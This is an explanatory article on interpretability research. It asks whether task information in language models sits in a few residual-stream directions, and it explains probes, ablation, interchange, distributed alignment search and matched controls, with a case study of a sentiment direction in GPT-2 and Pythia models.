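# Is task-relevant information in language models concentrated in a few residual-stream directions?

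## What does it mean for information to sit in a few directions?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each word or word fragment in a prompt, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, and it uses these lists to make its prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, often report that a piece of information, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true, lies along one or a few directions in the space of these numbers. If all the information a task needs were stored this way, we could explain how the model does the task with a few numbers instead of thousands. The information could also be spread across hundreds of directions or stored in several copies.

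### One running vector per token

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, gives the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter version, Llama-3-8B. Its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a token covers about four characters of English on average. The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the current token, giving some earlier tokens more weight than others. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, expanding it to 14,336 intermediate values, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking the result back to 4,096.

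Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so after layer 10 the vector equals the embedding plus everything that ten layers of heads and MLPs have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. What one component adds stays in the sum until another cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last token into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from those scores.

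Each token position has its own residual-stream vector, or state. A prompt of fifty tokens therefore has fifty states after each layer of Llama-3-8B, or 204,800 numbers in total.

### Directions, subspaces and features

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. A state's coefficient along a direction measures how much of the state lies along it. The coefficient is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. For example, if a state had only three numbers, (3, 4, 2), its coefficient along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would be 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. Subtracting five times the direction leaves (0, 0, 2), which has nothing along that direction. All combinations of this direction and a second one, (0, 0, 1), form a subspace, here a plane. The rank of a subspace is the number of independent directions in it, so the plane has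 rank two. Everything at right angles to a subspace is its complement. In Llama-3-8B, where a state has 4,096 numbers, a subspace of rank 10 has a complement of rank 4,086.

A direction usually combines all 4,096 numbers rather than picking out one, so information can be spread across every coordinate and still have rank one, meaning it lies along a single direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, the model would behave exactly as before, so single coordinates have no special status.

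A feature is a property of the text or task that the model represents, for example that a passage is in French. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write a state as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength in the text. They expect this arrangement because networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

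It is unsettled how widely the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions. The weak version cannot be refuted, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The result can depend on the choice of feature alone. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear decoders distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis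 Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

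Storing more features than there are dimensions makes the features interfere with one another. When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the coefficient along its own direction is 1, but the coefficients along its two neighbours are 0.31 and those along the remaining two are −0.81. The network can tolerate these errors because the features seldom occur together and its nonlinear step filters out some of the errors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found that the number of dimensions a linear decoder needs to recover every feature grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but roughly with the square of the number present at once.

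Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that stores a feature can differ from the one that best decodes it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a two-number state and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 gives (2.6, 0.8). Reading along the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high because happy adds 0.6 in that direction. A decoder with weights (1, −0.75) cancels happy's contribution and gets 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength. But editing the state along those weights would change happy as well as cat.

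### Decodable, used, needed

Researchers call a trained decoder of this kind a linear probe. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read out. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that is not evidence that the pond represents the word.

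The claim that the model uses the information at that place is separate from the claim that the information is there. To support it, one has to change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat presence as a claim about association and use as a higher-level claim about intervention, and insist that evidence of association does not justify a claim about intervention.

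Experiments show that probes can decode information from directions that have little effect on a model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies networks that process strings of balanced brackets, where the true nesting depth can be computed at every point. Probes recovered the depth even on inputs unlike the training data, yet removing the subspaces they found had almost no effect on behaviour. In ordinary language models, the effect of such directions varies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover a concept's parent category in all four models tested, but the directions they found had a fair amount of control over word predictions in Llama 3.1 8B and little in Qwen3 14B.

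A direction that the model uses may still account for only a small part of its behaviour. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to detect whether an answer is correct. In Qwen2-7B, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about 94% of the time. Pushing the model's states along the probe's direction shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. This shows that the direction affects the output, but the shift is far too small to show that most of the model's accuracy depends on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports similarly limited effects for a true/false probe. Removing features chosen for their alignment with the probe seldom changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed it nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

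### Necessity and sufficiency

A direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. Researchers test this with directional ablation, which deletes the direction's coefficient or sets it to a fixed value. A direction is sufficient if transplanting its coefficient alone, from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, restores the behaviour. This test is called interchange.

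Neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but when both are missing, restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but removing one does no harm because the other is still there. Trained models do contain this kind of redundancy, including "backup" attention heads that compensate when researchers disable the usual ones. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of a transplant depends on the difference between the two runs, the effect of a removal depends on the value in the run itself, and neither effect bounds the other.

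Sufficiency also applies only to the difference between the prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Both are about politics and call for a country, so transplanting activations between them can only reveal the parts of the model that deal with the difference. If exchanging one direction turns "Germany" into "America", that direction is sufficient for switching the country, but whatever makes the model answer with a country was already in place.

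### Few of what?

The number of directions depends on whether we count them per feature, per task, per layer or per model. A single feature may need only one direction, while a task may draw on a dozen features. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives each layer its own vector space, so a sentiment direction at layer 10 and another at layer 20 would count as two. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looks for a few dimensions that the entire network shares, so it counts per model.

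Counting directions is hardest when an intervention covers many token positions. Suppose an experimenter picks ten directions at one layer and exchanges the coefficients along them at each of fifty positions. The subspace has rank 10, but the experiment changes 500 numbers, which can carry different information at each position. If the ten directions also vary by position, there may be up to 500 directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) avoids this confusion by defining the site of an intervention as a set of layer-and-position pairs. In one of its examples, on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the whole state at either word, early in the network, moves the model's verdict about half as far as copying the states at every position. A direction that works only when exchanged at every position is therefore weaker evidence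 of concentration than one that has the same effect at a single word.

The number of directions also depends on the question being asked. For correctness, Cho and colleagues distinguish three sets of dimensions: those the states occupy, the two to eight in which a probe best separates right answers from wrong ones, and those along which swapping the states' values flips the predicted correctness. They find at most five dimensions in the last set.

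### What each kind of code predicts

The strong claim is that the information for a task lies in a low-rank subspace at a specified site. If so, removing that subspace should reduce performance to chance. Swapping in its value from another input should change the output about as much as swapping the entire state, while swapping the complement should have little effect. Removing or swapping a random subspace of the same rank should also have little effect. If the information is instead spread across many directions, each carrying a small share, the effects should be gradual and no small subspace should stand out. If there are duplicate copies of the information, each sufficient to determine the answer, the results will be mixed.

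| How the model stores the information | Remove the few directions | Exchange only those directions | Exchange the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Performance falls to chance | Answer switches | Answer hardly moves |
| Spread out | Small loss, larger as rank grows | Small shift | Answer switches |
| Duplicated | Little loss | Answer switches | Answer switches |

Older arguments for spread-out codes do not settle which row is right. Millière and Buckner recall that networks degrade gracefully, meaning that performance declines gradually when researchers disable units at random. But a feature along one direction that mixes all 4,096 coordinates would also survive the loss of a hundred coordinates almost intact, even though removing that direction would erase the feature at once.

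Cho and colleagues use decoding results to argue that the information is concentrated. On GPT-2, their probe's ranking score falls from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, where 0.5 is guessing. They reason that extra dimensions should do no harm if the signal were spread out. This is decent evidence that a probe trained on few labelled examples needs few dimensions, but it does little to establish whether other directions hold copies of the information.

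Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on one direction worked. In BAGEL, a probe could read the information, but intervening on one direction or on a rank-16 subspace had no effect specific to that information. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities.

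The answer matters to anyone who wants to monitor a model, because computing a coefficient takes one dot product per token. A low-rank signal also takes little data to find. On GPT-2, Cho and colleagues reached 90% of their full-dataset score with 25 labelled examples. But a probe trained on one dataset scored only 0.39–0.66 on others, and joint training on several datasets raised the range to 0.73–0.91, in instruction-tuned models of a billion parameters or more.

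Editing requires more of a direction than monitoring does. Deleting a direction to remove a behaviour works only if the direction is necessary for that behaviour. If the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere, the behaviour can return. Joshi and colleagues describe accurate probes whose directions don't reliably steer the model, and ablations that suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but become unreliable when the prompts change.

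## How do researchers test whether a direction matters?

Researchers test a direction in five steps. They build inputs that differ in one feature, use them to find a candidate direction, change the model's states along it, measure the effect on the output, and repeat the change along directions that should not matter. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, carried out all five steps on Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 80 layers. Given 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, the model answered 58 and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. Jalal-Kamali tested whether a single direction determines which of the two responses the model gives.

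### Building contrasting inputs

The cleanest design uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature being tested. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tests sentiment with pairs such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". Both sentences have the same number of tokens, so every state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

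A pair of prompts can reveal only what differs between them, so researchers choose the pair to fit their question. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation shows where the model processes the language.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's internal states on identical text. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference between the model's states as it read the answer must come from the description.

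Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. When they tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the measured importance of a group of MLP layers around layer 16 peaked two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping words instead.

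Jalal-Kamali used two groups of prompts, sorted by how the model responded, rather than pairs, so the groups may also differ in wording. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B's states predicted the response with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (guessing gives 0.5). But a probe on the states of a much smaller model, which had produced none of the responses, reached 0.72. More than half of the first probe's advantage over guessing could therefore come from properties of the prompts that any competent model represents.

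### Finding a candidate direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. We average the states of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. If the states for positive reviews average (2, 3, 1) and those for negative reviews average (−1, −1, 1), the difference is (3, 4, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for states h from one group and low for states from the other. The direction is w divided by its length. A probe can cancel interference from other features, but with few examples its weights may depend heavily on which examples it was trained on. Jalal-Kamali estimated directions separately on two halves of the prompts. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions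 from a regularised regression had a similarity of only 0.29, although they separated new prompts about equally well.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a scaling problem that also affects probes. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary, so the probe's direction can be one along which the states barely vary. In one pretrained model Jiang tested, the states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing a low-variance direction changes little, even if the model uses the feature.

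Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, without using the labels. This works if the feature is the main thing that varies across the inputs, as in a set of film reviews that differ only in their adjectives and verbs.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also find directions without labels. An SAE is a small network that computes a long list of activations from a state, f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then rebuilds the state as W_dec f + b_dec. It is trained to reconstruct the state accurately with few non-zero activations. Each entry of f is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. There are many more features than dimensions in the state, and the researcher still has to choose among them. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language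 Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for directions for individual languages. They took each feature's average activation on text in one language, subtracted its average on nine others, and kept the features with the largest differences.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable the model computes, which implies how the output should change if that variable took its value from another input. DAS rotates the state, replaces the first k rotated coordinates with those from the other input, rotates back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the hypothesis, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher must choose k, usually by trying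 several values. Boundless DAS, a later version introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), avoids this search by also learning the size of the subspace.

Of these five methods, only DAS uses the effect of an intervention to fit the direction. The others find directions along which states differ, but don't show whether the model uses them. DAS can therefore find useful directions that the others miss. However, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that it can also find a direction that works through a normally inactive pathway.

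For a prominent feature, the choice of method for finding its direction may matter little. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the difference-in-means direction for sentiment had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the probe direction and 0.87 with the direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of the three.

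### Changing the state

Let h be a state in the run under study, s the state at the same place in a run on another input, and v a direction. For a subspace of rank k, we put k perpendicular directions side by side as the columns of a matrix P. Multiplying a state by PPᵀ keeps the part inside the subspace and discards the rest. With h = (3, 1, 2), s = (1, 3, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coefficient of h along v is 2.6 and that of s is 3. The interventions then give:

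| Intervention | Formula | New state | Coefficient along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h − (h·v)v | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
| Replacement by a mean coefficient m, here 1 | h + (m − h·v)v | (2.04, −0.28, 2) | 1 |
| Interchange | h + PPᵀ(s − h) | (3.24, 1.32, 2) | 3 |
| Exchange of the complement | s + PPᵀ(h − s) | (0.76, 2.68, 0) | 2.6 |
| Whole-state patching | s | (1, 3, 0) | 3 |
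| Steering, here with α = 2 | h + αv | (4.2, 2.6, 2) | 4.6 |

Ablation sets the coefficient to zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value. If every input gives a coefficient between 2 and 4, zero is outside the normal range. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider it slightly more principled to replace the coefficient with its mean, which also removes the differences between inputs but keeps the coefficient at a typical value. Both methods change some states more than others, so they remove uneven amounts of signal.

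Interchange uses a coefficient from a real run, and researchers can copy it either way between the runs of two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. Copying a clean coefficient into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and copying a corrupted coefficient into the clean run tests necessity.

Another test of sufficiency is isolation, which keeps only PPᵀh and deletes the complement. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside ablation. Isolation is a harsh test because the complement also holds whatever the model needs to produce any sensible answer.

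Steering has no natural limit, since the researcher chooses α. Jalal-Kamali added multiples of the difference in means to the states after layer 40 while the model wrote its responses to 50 held-out prompts. The model replied with a clarifying question to none of the prompts at α = −12, 40% without steering, and 86% at α = +12. This effect is large, but the median state at this layer has a length of 12.1, so the largest push was about as long as the state itself. The result shows how the model responds when the coefficient is forced to an extreme value, not that the coefficient's ordinary variation determines the response.

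### Choosing layers and positions

Researchers usually begin with a sweep, patching the whole state at each layer and position in turn and recording the effect. *PatchLens* (2026) describes this as normal research practice. The sweep shows where the difference between the prompts matters and gives a benchmark for the effect of patching a smaller subspace.

A strong effect at a late layer is weak evidence that the model computed the answer there, because earlier layers may have already computed it. In the extreme case, patching the final token's state after the last layer simply copies the other prompt's prediction.

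Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to test, because the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the one where removing its direction affects the model most. Jiang fine-tuned the 12-layer model Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets are nested. Probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. Some probes also reach perfect accuracy at several consecutive layers, so choosing the most accurate layer means choosing arbitrarily among them.

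The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector. Jiang warns that for some models, standard software applies a final normalisation to the last state it returns. If a researcher fits a direction to this normalised state and then removes the direction from the unnormalised state, the probe and the intervention act on different vectors.

Later layers can restore a direction that was removed at an earlier one. If we delete it from every token's state at the output of layer 10, the MLP in layer 11 may recompute it from the same information in the remaining directions. If we delete it at only one token, attention heads can also copy it from other tokens. Jalal-Kamali therefore removed the direction at all 80 layers. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. Each direction was tested on the set it had not been fitted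 to. When a random direction was removed instead, the counts were 19 and 23.

Removing the direction at every layer prevents later layers from writing it back, but shows only that the model depends on the direction somewhere in its 80 layers. It also assumes that a direction fitted at layer 40 means the same thing at layers 5 and 75.

### Measuring the effect

The most common measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer token minus its score for another. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", this could be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general tendency to name cities, cancels out.

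Zhang and Nanda convert the logit difference into a recovery rate. They subtract the corrupted run's logit difference from the patched run's, then divide by the difference between the clean and corrupted values. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the recovery rate is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A rate of 0 means patching left the logit difference unchanged, and a rate of 1 means patching restored it to its clean value.

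A high recovery rate can be misleading because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, an intervention that merely damages the model tends to even out its scores. In the example, removing all preference between the two cities would give a logit difference of 0 and a recovery rate of 0.5, even though no information about the Eiffel Tower had reached the model. They advise checking each answer's score separately.

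Probabilities are harder to compare across experiments. Adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda add that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer, because the right answer's probability may already be close to zero in a corrupted run.

Some researchers instead report the flip rate, the share of examples in which the top-scoring answer changes. This rate is easy to understand, but it counts a shift slightly too small to change the answer as no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and think yes-or-no measures suit a final check.

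Interchange intervention accuracy is stricter than a flip rate because it compares the output with the prediction of a specific hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to answer "true" if two pairs of objects both match or both don't. The correct answer for (A, A, B, C) is "false", because only the left pair matches. One hypothesis is that the network computes whether the left pair matches and stores the result in a subspace. If so, replacing that result with one from an input whose left pair doesn't match should change the answer to "true". The accuracy is the share of such replacements that give the predicted answer.

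DAS reached 100% for the hypothesis that the network stores one result for each pair, while the best search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%. For the rival hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity, DAS never exceeded 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers can misdescribe what a subspace records even when its accuracy is perfect. In the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that scored 100% and seemed to record whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts that recorded the identities of the two words, so the model had not necessarily stored the relation between them. The subspace was also large, with 256 of the 768 dimensions. Geiger and colleagues measured these scores on the pairs that DAS had trained on, whereas *Addressing divergent representations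 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures accuracy on new pairs.

### Comparing with controls

The most basic control is to remove a random direction. If this does as much damage as removing the candidate direction, the damage comes from disturbing the state, not from losing the feature. A single random direction may be unrepresentative, so *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses ten for each concept-model pair.

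A random direction can score above zero, so a direction that does no better may still look moderately successful. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how Qwen2.5-3B chooses between two competing values. Exchanging the coefficient along the difference in means gave a score of 0.583, the same as a random direction. A single DAS direction reached 0.883 and a rank-4 subspace reached 1, so the evidence for a low-rank code is the amount by which these scores exceed 0.583.

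Random directions are often a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of a state's squared length, while a candidate direction may account for far more. Jiang therefore also removed random directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing these eliminated at most 0.4% of the models' accuracy above chance, which rules out the explanation that any equally large change would reduce accuracy as much as removing the probe's direction.

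It also helps to check that the control affected the model's output. When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction, the wording changed in 42 of 50 responses on one set of prompts, but the number of clarifying questions barely changed.

The size of the change an intervention makes to the model's state is a poor guide to its effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) splits a steering vector into a part inside a small subspace, to which the scores for the answer letters A, B and C are especially sensitive, and a part perpendicular to that subspace. In one test, the perpendicular part had 84.6% of the vector's squared length but produced only 1.0% of its effect. Random vectors inside the subspace were also much weaker than the real one, so lying in a sensitive subspace isn't enough to give a vector a strong effect.

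When researchers remove a whole subspace, they need to compare the result with removing a random subspace of the same rank, because deleting many directions harms the model whatever those directions contain. Jiang repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction and fitted another. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional states that tracked bracket nesting, removing 100 of these directions lowered accuracy above chance by 93%, while removing 100 random directions lowered it by 59%. The difference is much clearer at rank 32, where accuracy above chance fell by 83% with the probe directions removed and by 4% with random ones removed.

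A matched-rank control doesn't account for the fitting used to find the subspace. With 8,192 numbers per state and only 100 prompts, a probe can separate any two groups perfectly. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole fitting procedure each time to measure the accuracy that meaningless labels would give. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) applies the same kind of control to a training method, and a subspace built from shuffled labels brought little improvement. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS by running it on untrained networks. It found no subspace that worked in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because DAS then had many random structures to search through.

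Exchanging the complement tests whether information outside the subspace can also change the answer. When an experiment covers every token position at one layer, this control is the same as exchanging the subspace the other way. In the worked example, putting the complement of s into h gives (0.76, 2.68, 0), which is s with its coefficient changed from 3 to 2.6, the coefficient of h. Researchers who exchange a subspace both ways at all positions have therefore already tested the complement.

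These controls don't test whether the intervention affects other abilities. Deng and colleagues checked this by removing the top two SAE features for a language and measuring how well the model predicted text in that language and in others. Its predictions became much worse in that language but changed little in most others. In some layers, removing two French features together worsened French predictions by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so testing features one at a time would have understated their importance.

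*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses "necessary" and "sufficient" only for the effects of an intervention on one trained model and the inputs tested, not in their strict logical sense. With that restriction, the tests support these claims:

| Test | Positive result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | It classifies new states correctly | Neither; the information is readable |
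| Ablation or replacement by the mean | Performance falls far more than with matched controls | Necessity of the direction, though other directions may hold the same information |
| Interchange from corrupted to clean run | The clean answer disappears | Necessity of the clean value |
| Interchange from clean to corrupted run | The clean answer returns | Sufficiency for the difference between the two prompts |
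| Isolation | Performance survives without the complement | Sufficiency for the task at that site |
| Exchange of the complement | The answer stays the same | Sufficiency of the subspace to hold the answer in place |
| Steering | Behaviour changes with α | Only control from outside |

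## How much of a sentiment judgement does one direction carry, and at which words?

Sentiment, meaning whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, is the clearest case in which researchers have measured both how much one direction matters and at which words. Tigges and colleagues did this in 2023, early in this line of research. They used small models, mainly GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fitted a direction to artificial film reviews, then swapped and removed it while the models judged real reviews.

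### Finding the direction

The artificial reviews all have the same form, for example "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". The researchers fitted the direction to the model's states at 55 adjectives and kept 30 other adjectives and all eight verbs for testing.

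Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction with five methods: difference in means, a linear probe, PCA, DAS and k-means clustering, which sorts the states into two groups without labels and takes the line between the groups' centres. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, difference in means and the probe gave nearly the same direction, and the least similar pair, k-means and DAS, had a cosine similarity of 0.73. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate a single direction. But at a cosine of 0.73, 47% of one direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other, which is enough for the two to have quite different effects on a model.

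The direction also tracks sentiment in ordinary text. The researchers took the web-page tokens whose coefficients were in the highest and lowest 0.1% and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. The coefficient agreed with the label for 78–89% of these tokens, depending on the method. The coefficient also changes with context. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", where a negation reverses a negative word, the coefficient at that word switched from negative to positive between layers 1 and 10 in 78–100% of 27 examples.

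### Swapping the direction between reviews

For real text, the researchers used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They kept the phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, which excluded 17%, and matched them by length into 460 pairs. Within each pair, they gave one phrase the other's coefficient along the direction, in a single layer, and checked whether the model's answer switched between "Positive" and "Negative". These are the results at the best layer for each method:

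| Direction or subspace | Answers switched, templates | Answers switched, real reviews | Shift in logit difference, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% | 35.9% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
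| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Replacing one phrase's coefficients along the DAS direction with another's, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, switched every answer on the templates. It moved the logit difference by 109.8%, further than swapping the entire state would. On real reviews, the same replacement switched 53.5% of answers. Swapping the entire state at every token would have switched all of them, because the later layers would then have computed the same thing as they did for the other phrase.

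Differences in wording between the paired phrases may have lowered this figure. The phrases match only in number of tokens, so "dull" in one may line up with "the" in the other. A swap can then give "the" a strongly negative coefficient, which it would never normally have. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that the phrase's sentiment lay in other dimensions.

DAS switched three times as many real-review answers here as the difference in means did, a much larger gap than the cosine similarities in GPT-2 small would suggest. DAS may have estimated the direction better because it fits it to the model's output. But Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit its training data and push states outside their normal range. Without DAS, the evidence that one direction controls sentiment in real reviews is modest.

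Adding a second and third dimension made DAS worse on real reviews. In GPT-2 small, extra dimensions improved its results on the training templates but not on a new kind of sentence, which suggests that they captured quirks of the templates. This is good evidence that one dimension is enough for the templates, but weaker evidence about real reviews. The training sentences differed only in whether two words were positive or negative, so DAS could not learn anything else that sentiment might involve.

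The direction transferred best to real reviews in the middle layers. K-means directions fitted to adjectives showed a similar pattern when tested on adverbs in sentences about how a traveller walked. In GPT-2 medium, they did no better than guessing in the first few layers but classified 94.7% of the adverbs correctly at layer 11. This suggests that the middle layers represent sentiment in a more general form than the early ones.

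One objection to two-way tasks is that a single direction must decide the answer at the end of any model, however widely the information was spread before that. This is because the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative" is, apart from a final normalisation, a dot product of the last state with one fixed direction. The success in the middle layers also answers this objection, because finding an effective direction there is more informative than finding one at the end.

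### Removing the direction

The removal experiments used the larger Pythia-2.8b. The researchers selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They removed the DAS direction at every layer, first from all tokens and then only from commas. In a further test, they replaced the entire state at each comma with the average comma state.

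| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction from all tokens | 71% | 62% |
| Remove random directions from all tokens | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| Remove the sentiment direction from commas | 18% | 82% |
| Replace entire comma states with their average | 17% | 81% |

The accuracy losses of 76% and 36% in the paper's abstract are shares of the model's accuracy above chance. Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 100% can lose 50 points before it reaches chance. Removing the direction from all tokens lowered accuracy by 38 points (38/50 = 76%), and removing it from commas lowered it by 18 points (18/50 = 36%).

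The commas' share of the total effect depends on the measure. They account for 18 of the 38 points of accuracy lost, or 47%, which is why Tigges and colleagues attribute nearly half of the direction's contribution to commas. But they account for only 18/71 of the fall in the logit difference, or about 25%. Accuracy, like a flip rate, misses shifts too small to change the answer, so the logit difference better measures how much sentiment information passes through the commas.

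With the direction removed, the model still scored 12 points above guessing and kept 29% of its logit difference. The researchers suggest that they may have missed some of the mechanism, that the information may be spread over other components and layers, or that later components may have compensated for the damage. The DAS direction may also fit real reviews imperfectly, in which case a better one would remove more.

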